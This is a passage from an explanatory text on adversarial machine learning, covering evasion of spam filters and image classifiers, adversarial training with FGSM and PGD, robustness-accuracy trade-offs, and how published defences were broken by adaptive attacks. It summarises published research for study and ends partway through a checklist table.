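The filter blocks x if the gap is above zero, so the spammer has to bring it down to zero or below. Changing feature i to a new value v lowers the log-odds by an amount gᵢ(v), the gain, and costs Wᵢ(v). Let dᵢ(v) be 1 if he makes that change and 0 if he doesn't. The cheapest disguise is the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

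minimise Σ Wᵢ(v)·dᵢ(v)

subject to Σ gᵢ(v)·dᵢ(v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature

He uses the disguise only if it costs less than he gains by getting the message through, which is V(legit, spam) − V(spam, spam).

In an invented example, a message has a gap of 2.5. The spammer can add one word for a gain of 1.0 at a cost of 1, add another for a gain of 1.5 at a cost of 2, or rewrite the main sentence for a gain of 2.6 at a cost of 4. Neither word closes the gap alone, but the two together close it exactly at a cost of 3, which is less than the cost of rewriting the sentence. He therefore adds both words if success is worth more than 3 to him, and otherwise sends the message unaltered.

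With thousands of possible changes, nobody can try every combination. Dalvi and colleagues round the gains to whole units and build the answer up one feature at a time. Let M(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w units with changes to the first i features. Then

M(i, w) = lowest value over v of [Wᵢ(v) + M(i − 1, w − gᵢ(v))]

where leaving the feature alone counts as a change with no gain and no cost. M is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if w is still positive when no features remain. In units of 0.1, the example has a gap of 25 and gains of 10, 15 and 26. The program finds that the two words cost 3, compares this with 4 for the sentence, and keeps the words.

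### Counting the spam behind a message

A filter designer who can calculate the disguise can also reverse the calculation. When a message x′ arrives, the designer asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if a spammer would have sent it without changes. The other probabilities stay as they were, because legitimate senders don't disguise their mail. The filter then compares the two utilities as before, using P_A instead of the old probability.

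In the example, suppose that each of the two words occurs in half of legitimate mail. The four versions of the message are then equally common in legitimate mail, say two in a million messages each. The gains determine how often each version occurs as spam before any disguise.

| Version | Legitimate | Spam | Cost of completing the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 2 | 134 | 3 |
| First word only | 2 | 49 | 2 |
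| Second word only | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Both words | 2 | 11 | none |

The ordinary filter gives the version with both words odds of 11 to 2 of being spam, which is exactly the threshold of 5.5. Calling it spam gives a utility of 11 − 20 = −9, and calling it legitimate gives −11 + 2 = −9. The filter blocks a message only if blocking has the higher utility, so this one passes.

If success is worth more than 3 to the spammer, he turns all four versions into the one with both words. Assuming no other spam takes that form, 224 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones now contain both words. Classifying these messages as spam gives 224 − 20 = 204, and classifying them as legitimate gives −222. The revised filter therefore blocks them all, including the 2 legitimate ones.

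A real message can have an enormous number of possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search by proving that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for x, it is also the cheapest disguise for any message that already has some of the same changes. The program can therefore start with originals that differ from x′ in a single feature. In the example, these alone bring the spam count to 11 + 49 + 30 = 90, which is enough to block the message. Counting only these originals gives a lower estimate, which Dalvi and colleagues found worked well in practice.

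### Results on real mail

They tested the method on two collections of e-mail. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and the other collection has 642 legitimate and 789 spam. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. He lost 1 point for each added word in one scenario, 0.1 points for each added character in another, and 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym in a third. The penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 points. On Ling-Spam, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages.

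| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Revised filter, added words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Revised filter, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the revised filter did as well as if nobody had attacked. Counting each added character against the spammer, rather than each added word, made little difference. The revised filter recovered less when the spammer used synonyms, but it still blocked most of the spam. It blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test with the lowest penalty. The ordinary filter had blocked one or two.

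The spammer in these experiments followed the equations of the filter's designers and had the costs they had assumed. The results show that the calculation works if the spammer behaves as predicted, but not how well the filter would do against one who behaves differently.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the scenario with added words over repeated rounds, with the spammer and the filter adapting in turn. In each round, the spammer assumed the current filter was naive Bayes and retrained his model of it on its verdicts. The revised filter had much higher utility than the ordinary one in every round, but its utility kept switching between two values, the same cycling that occurs in coevolution. Once spammers had added a good word to their messages, it became common in spam and was no longer good. They stopped using it, it became rare in spam again, and two rounds later it was again listed as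 a good word.

### When the assumptions fail

Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows everything about the filter and plays optimally, yet doesn't know that the filter has been adjusted. Their own results make the assumption of full knowledge less of a problem than it seems, because a spammer who can send enough test messages to a fixed linear filter can find a disguise nearly as good as the best one without seeing the filter's weights.

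The assumption that each side moves once causes more trouble. In the invented example, the revised filter is built to assume that a spammer would always disguise the version with neither word. It therefore counts no spam and two legitimate messages for that version, and lets it through. A spammer who knows about the revision, or who doesn't bother to alter anything, can then get the most obvious form of his spam delivered. Dalvi and colleagues noted a benefit of this effect, which is that legitimate mail that looks like undisguised spam now gets delivered too. They report how the ordinary filter performed on unaltered spam, but not how the revised one did.

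Errors about costs have similar effects. If the designer believes success is worth only 0.5 to the spammer, he will expect no disguises. The spam count for the version with both words then stays at 11, and the filter lets that version through, even if success is really worth 5 and all 224 spam messages arrive in that form. Dalvi and colleagues thought each player could usually make a rough guess at the other's costs, and left the effect of wrong guesses to later work.

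Later researchers addressed these problems by changing the model of the spammer. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) left out the spammer's costs. They assumed an opponent who could delete up to a fixed number of features from each message, and trained the classifier to do as well as possible against the worst deletion. This discourages reliance on a few telling words. The designer still has to choose how many deletions to allow, and a filter trained for the worst case may be less accurate on unaltered mail. Deletion also models misspelled spam words better than added good words.

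In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer had the filter's owner and the spammer choose at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues had considered this approach but judged it too hard to compute in general. Brückner and Scheffer worked out conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists and a program can find it. If the conditions don't hold, the two sides may prepare for different equilibria, and neither strategy is then necessarily good. Their *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) has the filter's owner move first and the spammer respond after seeing the filter. This order is closer to what happens when a filter is on public sale, and it removes the assumption that the spammer is unaware of the defence.

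Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks set out adversarial risk analysis in 2009, and Naveiro and colleagues applied it to classification ten years later. It drops the assumption that each side knows the other's utilities. The designer uses probabilities to describe his uncertainty about the spammer and averages over what the spammer might do. Suppose that in the example he thinks there is an even chance that the spammer disguises his messages at all. The version with both words then has an expected spam count of 11 + ½ × (134 + 49 + 30) = 117.5, and the version with neither word has 67. Against two legitimate messages each, both are far above the threshold of 5.5, so the filter blocks both the disguised form and the obvious one.

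The designer still has to supply those probabilities and, in all of these models, a list of the changes the spammer can make. A model that covers only added and deleted words leaves out moving the text into a picture, which many spammers did from 2005.

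## Attacking and retraining an image classifier

A spammer who can't see a filter's weights has to find good words by trial and error, but an attacker who knows an image classifier's weights can calculate how to change thousands of pixels at once. The calculation uses the gradient, which has one number for each input, showing how fast the classifier's score or loss would rise if that input increased slightly. Training programs already compute gradients to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead.

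Pictures suit this method well. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021) that an attacker can alter every pixel and still have a valid picture, whereas altering an arbitrary byte of a program may make it crash. They also note that image recognition has few real adversaries, apart from people such as those who tamper with the cameras of driverless cars. Researchers therefore chose most of the perturbation budgets in this work for convenience, and few of these budgets describe what a known attacker can do.

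### Following the gradient

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described a gradient attack that works on linear and nonlinear classifiers alike. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, above zero for malicious inputs and below zero for legitimate ones. The attacker starts with a malicious input x and looks for an altered version x′:

minimise g(x′), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ budget

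If an input only just passed, the classifier's owner could stop it by moving the threshold a little, so the attack pushes the score as low as it can. The program computes the gradient of g at the current input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step leads outside the budget, the program moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

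Biggio and colleagues first tried this on 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, using a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. The attack could change a picture by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about six of 255 levels per pixel. It made the classifier label a 3 as a 7, although the altered picture hardly looked like a 7.

Their main experiment used malicious PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. With the detector set to block 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword until that keyword's count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next.

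Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function after each layer, at first seemed much harder to evade. The reason was that their scores hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped early. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

minimise g(x′) − λ × (density of legitimate files around x′)

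λ sets the weight of the similarity term. This term gave the attack a gradient even where the classifier's score was flat, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. A gradient attack can therefore fail against a weak classifier just because its score is flat, and such failures later made some useless defences look effective.

An attacker with only a substitute model, trained on 100 files labelled with the real detector's verdicts, did almost as well. Biggio and colleagues suggested adding the generated attacks to the training set as a countermeasure, but thought this would probably make the detector block more legitimate files.

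### Changes too small to see

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little of a picture an attacker has to change. They set no budget. For a picture x and a wrong class l of the attacker's choice, they looked for the smallest change r that gives the classifier's answer l:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel value staying between 0 and 1

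Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Neural networks make this problem too hard to solve exactly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with one that a standard gradient-based optimiser can handle:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(f(x + r), l), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the classifier outputs l, and c sets the penalty for a larger change. The program tries different values of c to find a small change that still makes the classifier output l.

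The search found an altered version that fooled the network for every picture tried, on every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a large network for classifying photographs, labeled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness, or less than two of 255 levels.

Random changes of the same size have little effect. On handwritten digits, one small network got every training picture wrong after changes chosen to fool it, averaging 0.058 per pixel, but it made no mistakes when Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who tests a classifier with noisy pictures could therefore miss the problem.

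Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks not used in the search. Of those built against a network with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% fooled one with two layers of 100, while only 6.6% of those built against the smaller network fooled the larger one. Some also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. These results drew so much attention that many later papers treat them as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli consider a mistake.

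Szegedy and colleagues also tried retraining with a pool of adversarial examples. They mixed the pool into the training set and continually replaced some of the examples with new ones. The error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. This worked only when they altered the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the pictures. They presented the result as an improvement in ordinary accuracy and gave no figure for how well the retrained network resisted a new attack.

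### One step in the worst direction

The optimiser was too slow to run on every picture during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1. Every pixel then changes by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

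An invented linear classifier shows why so crude a step works. It has 1,000 inputs and weights that are all 0.02 in size, some positive and some negative. A positive score means "cup", and a certain picture of a cup scores 1.5. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. He lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Together they lower it by

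1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0

and the score drops from 1.5 to −0.5, which is no longer "cup".

Now suppose that he changes each input by 0.1 up or down at random. Each change still moves the score by 0.002, but about half of them raise it and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels out. The typical size of what remains is

0.002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06

and the picture still scores about 1.5. A random change would have to be about 24 times its typical size to flip the answer. Both attackers used the same budget on every input. The effect of the aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the effect of the random one grows only with its square root. With 10,000 such inputs, the figures would be 20 and 0.2.

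Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers build networks that behave almost linearly over short distances, because these are easier to train, so many small changes can add up. The success of the one-step attack supports this view, since the step is calculated as if the loss were linear near the picture. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That is a large step, but people can still read the digits, because each pixel is close to either black or white. On a photograph, a step equal to the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a larger network.

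The attack was now cheap enough to use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gave equal weight to untouched and attacked pictures:

½ · loss(f(x), y) + ½ · loss(f(x′), y)

The program computed x′ from the current weights each time, so the attacks changed with the network. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also improved a little. An enlarged version of the network got 98.86% of the test pictures right without adversarial training, and an average of 99.22% with it. Training with random noise of the same size left accuracy on attacked pictures at 10% to 14%, about where it had been.

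The 82.1% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. When the retrained network misclassified an attacked picture, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Many steps within the budget

On a curved loss, the best direction at the original picture may no longer be the best one a short distance away. An attack that takes several small steps can check the gradient again after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this in 2016, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both their training and their tests. They called it projected gradient descent, or PGD:

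xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ)]

The attack starts at a random point within the budget, and α is the size of one step. Π is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest point within the budget. If the budget limits the change to each pixel value, projection clips every value to the allowed range. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, for example, a pixel that began at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108.

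The formula needs the gradient, but an attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a method by Chen and others that raises and lowers one pixel value by a small amount h and compares the results:

estimated gradient for pixel value i = [score with i raised by h − score with i lowered by h] / 2h

Lowd and Meek's spammer learned the weights of a linear filter in a similar way, by varying one feature at a time. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so estimating one complete gradient takes 6,144 queries. This formula is of little use if the classifier returns only its final answer, because a tiny change usually doesn't change the answer.

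### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. To train against an attacker, Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any allowed change δ can produce:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over δ within the budget of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

The attacker solves the maximization problem, and the defender solves the minimization problem. In coevolution, the attacker must use one plan for the whole battle, but here the attacker can choose a different change for each picture.

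For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly. The attacker can lower the score for the right class by up to ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. In the cup example, that sum is 20, so the score drops by 0.1 × 20 = 2.0. Halving all the weights would not help, because it would also halve the original score. The classifier has to get more of its score from fewer or more informative inputs. If it could get the same score of 1.5 from 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, the sum would be 10, the attack would lower the score by only 1.0, and the answer would still be "cup".

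For a neural network, nobody can compute the maximum exactly at a reasonable cost, so the program approximates it with PGD. The training loop is as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their right classes.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget and to the range of valid values.
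4. Repeat step 3 for the chosen number of rounds.
5. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their original classes, and adjust the weights to lower it.
6. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

This loop repeats the red team's search and the blue team's repair thousands of times without human help. It also avoids a weakness of the spam experiments, in which Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on a word list from a single search.

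Danskin's theorem implies that, under certain conditions, adjusting the weights at the attacked picture lowers the worst-case loss. The networks don't meet all of these conditions, and PGD may miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much the starting point mattered by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network trained against PGD resists every attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that their experiments couldn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

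Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attack change each value in an image by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. All figures in the table below are for the larger of their two networks.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
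| Against seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 6.4% to 95.6%. Accuracy was lower under stronger attacks, at 93.2% with 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% when taking the worst result from 20 runs of 100 steps.

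Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". They published their networks and invited other researchers to attack them.

Generative adversarial networks, like adversarial training, pit two sides against each other, but they serve a different purpose. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as a pair of networks, in which a generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is used to improve the generator, whereas adversarial training uses an attacker to improve a classifier. That attacker is usually a calculation with no weights of its own. A generative adversarial network can also be used to produce adversarial examples, but adversarial training doesn't require one.

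### Steps, budgets and computing time

The middle row of the table shows how one-step training can fail. The network did better on pictures attacked with a single step than on untouched ones, but it got every picture wrong under PGD. The single step produces a narrow range of changes, which the network can learn to recognise. Mądry and colleagues found this failure with large budgets. With small budgets, the loss is often nearly linear, so one step comes close to what PGD would find.

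Each extra step needs a gradient calculation that takes about as long as the one that updates the weights, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. One faster method uses the same pass through the network to update both the picture and the weights, which brings the training time close to that of ordinary training.

Other methods keep the single step but first add random noise to the picture. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one such method reached a robust accuracy of 22.68% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. Ten-step training reached 23.78%. At 32/255, the one-step method fell to zero, while ten-step training reached 4.13%. A further refinement raised the accuracy of one-step training to 3.46%, so the collapse at large budgets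 is at least partly avoidable.

Robust training also needs a larger network, which adds to the computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, each network gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training had produced accurate networks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, training against PGD lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13.3 percentage points for the smaller of their two main networks and by 7.9 for the larger.

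Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. For a modest network with ten-step training on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* reports 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

No classifier can succeed if an attacker can change each pixel by more than half of the full range, because the attacker can then turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 of the range. The paper had tested only with the one-step attack, which evidently had not found the most damaging changes.

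Training against one kind of change gives no assurance about others, because the loss includes only changes within the budget. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 limits how much each pixel value can change. Another common budget limits the total length of the change to 0.5, which allows an attacker to change a single value by half of the full range, about 16 times what the first budget permits. Neither budget covers rotated pictures, fog or stickers on road signs.

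When Mądry and colleagues inspected the network they had trained on digits, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. These removed faint marks by setting every pixel below a threshold to zero. This is a sensible defense against small changes in brightness, but it was fitted narrowly to the training limit of 0.3 per pixel, and accuracy dropped sharply once attacks could go slightly above that.

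The same network stayed fairly accurate when they limited the total length of the change instead. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because they measured accuracy using PGD attacks. Pixels below the threshold have no gradient, so PGD may have had little to follow, as in the attacks on PDF detectors. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models under three distance measures, and claims that testing under several measures exposes failures that testing under only one misses.

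### The current level

The figures from 2014 and 2017 are now out of date. Researchers compare image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust model in each category scored as follows (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

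| Data set and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy has risen from 45.8% to 75.28% at the same budget. AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD, so the real improvement is probably somewhat larger. An attacker allowed to change each value by about 3% can still make the best listed model misclassify a quarter of the test pictures. The ImageNet figure is for a budget half that size.

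These are the best results on a list that may be out of date, since its newest model is from 2024. Sources also differ on which model ranks first. The top four models in Bunzel's data all use a method called MeanSparse, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

The robust models in the table all have lower ordinary accuracy than the best ordinary models. That comparison overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The average drop in ordinary accuracy was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the limit on total length, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 with the limit per value, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Exact matches existed for only about half of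 the models, and the ordinary accuracies came from published papers and model collections rather than a uniform test.

Some researchers hold that no training method can remove this loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) supports this view with a theoretical analysis, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one input is +1 for a cup and −1 for anything else, but has the wrong sign in 10% of pictures. Another 1,000 inputs each average only +0.1 for a cup and −0.1 for anything else, and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +100 for a cup and −100 for anything else, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign is right for 99.9% of pictures.

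An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 can shift every weak input's average from +0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that relies on the sum of the weak inputs then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. The single strong input keeps its sign, because 0.2 is too little to turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this input is 90% accurate with or without an attack. No classifier can have both 99.9% accuracy without an attack and 90% accuracy under attack here, however much data or computing time its designer has.

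Zhang and colleagues, also in 2019, split the robust error into the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack and the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary between classes. For the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, the first share is 6.4% and the second is 18.3%. A designer who puts more weight on reducing the second may have to accept more of the first.

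Pang and colleagues (2022), by contrast, argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that much of the conflict comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right class probabilities change, which pushes the classifier to be smoother than the data. Others have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with better training or by combining classifiers. MixedNUTS, a model on the leaderboard, mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 4.27 points below the best of any model.

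The theoretical example proves that a conflict can exist, but it doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. People recognise a cup just as well after a change too faint for them to notice, which suggests that the picture still contains the information needed for a right answer. The experiments also suggest that at least some of the loss of ordinary accuracy is avoidable. The loss was smaller for Mądry and colleagues' larger network, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy rose on digits. The average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

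Bunzel interprets the evidence as showing that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial. In a few cases a robust model did better than the ordinary model it was matched with, by at most 0.4 points, though some of those matches were only approximate. An engineer who adopts adversarial training today can expect to lose some ordinary accuracy. Nobody has established how much of that loss on photographs would remain with better methods.

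## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and takes a lot of computing time, so researchers have proposed many other defences for image classifiers. Most of these looked strong in their designers' own tests. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers soon showed most of those tests were wrong or incomplete.

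A designer usually tests a new defence by running a standard attack such as PGD against it. If that attack is too weak, the measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

### How a rounding step hides errors

The invented cup classifier from the previous section, whose weights are all 0.02 in size, gives a picture of a cup a score of 1.5. Changing each input by 0.1 in the right direction brings the score down to −0.5. Suppose that the blue team adds a final step that rounds the score to the nearest 0.001. A tiny change to an input now usually leaves the score exactly where it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then computes

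x′ = x + 0.1 · sign(0) = x

and returns the original picture. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and stays there, with a score of about 1.5. Under both attacks, robust accuracy looks about as high as ordinary accuracy.

The rounding has not removed a single error, because the old change of 0.1 per input still gives a score of −0.5. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when he computes the gradient. If he can only query the classifier, he can measure the slope over a larger distance. Raising one input with a positive weight by 0.1 gives a score of 1.502, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 1.498:

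estimated gradient = (1.502 − 1.498) / 0.2 = 0.02

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give fine rounding as a case where black-box attacks work better than gradient attacks. They also found a published defence with much the same fault. It passed its output through log(exp(y)), which in theory returns y unchanged. In practice this step made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

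Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence makes useless by its design. They describe three kinds and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function with similar results stood in place of the awkward step.
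- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the picture or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process a picture in a long loop, for example to clean it. The attacker searches only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, and so doesn't need the loop's gradient.

### Three re-examinations

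Some defences try to detect altered pictures and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but had to train their own copy.

Even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. One had caught 99% of the pictures altered by simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of untouched pictures. Another worked on the handwritten digits in MNIST because their border pixels are almost always zero and standard attacks alter them. On colour photographs, it found no difference between altered and untouched pictures.

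The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner measured how much more he had to change the inputs than he would against an undefended network. Five detectors made no real difference, three made a slight one, and two helped only on simple data. One defence had trained the network to put adversarial examples in a separate class, and it caught 98.5% of the digits altered by the attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

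The most resistant detector ran the network several times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures if the answers varied. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. A blue team that stopped there would have reported that the defence worked. They traced the failure to the attack's loss, which varied too much in size for the optimiser to handle. With a new loss, averaged over several fixed versions of the network, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but people still couldn't see them.

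Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the seven had been proposed as a way of detecting adversarial examples rather than as a defence. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

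One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. The designers' own results contained a sign that the attack was weak, since pictures altered to fool a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access had lowered it only to 80%.

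In 2017, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. About a third were in 2018, and almost all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues therefore asked whether the better tests had produced better defences. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of each below its published figure, in most cases to that of a model without the defence.

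The result shows that an adaptive test by a defence's designers is not enough, but it does not estimate how many published defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, which made the score jump after tiny changes to the picture. Its designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

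Another of the thirteen defences added noise to a picture and rejected it if the class scores changed too much. Its designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks produce pictures that the classifier is unusually sure or unusually unsure about, which makes them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its class scores matched those of an untouched picture from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these, and none when the attack also took the noise into account. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

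Image defences continued to fail in this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a newer defence and found that it had very little robustness. Researchers who tested defences for language models in 2025 found the same pattern.

### Checking the test itself

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. The designer first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers make the same assumption about their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. The designer may likewise keep part of a defence secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the classifier's answers, as with random numbers drawn afresh for each picture. The designer should not assume that the attacker can compute only a few steps, since hardly any real attacker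 could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

The main checks, and the results that should make a designer suspicious, are as follows.

| Check | Result that signals a faulty test |
|---|---|
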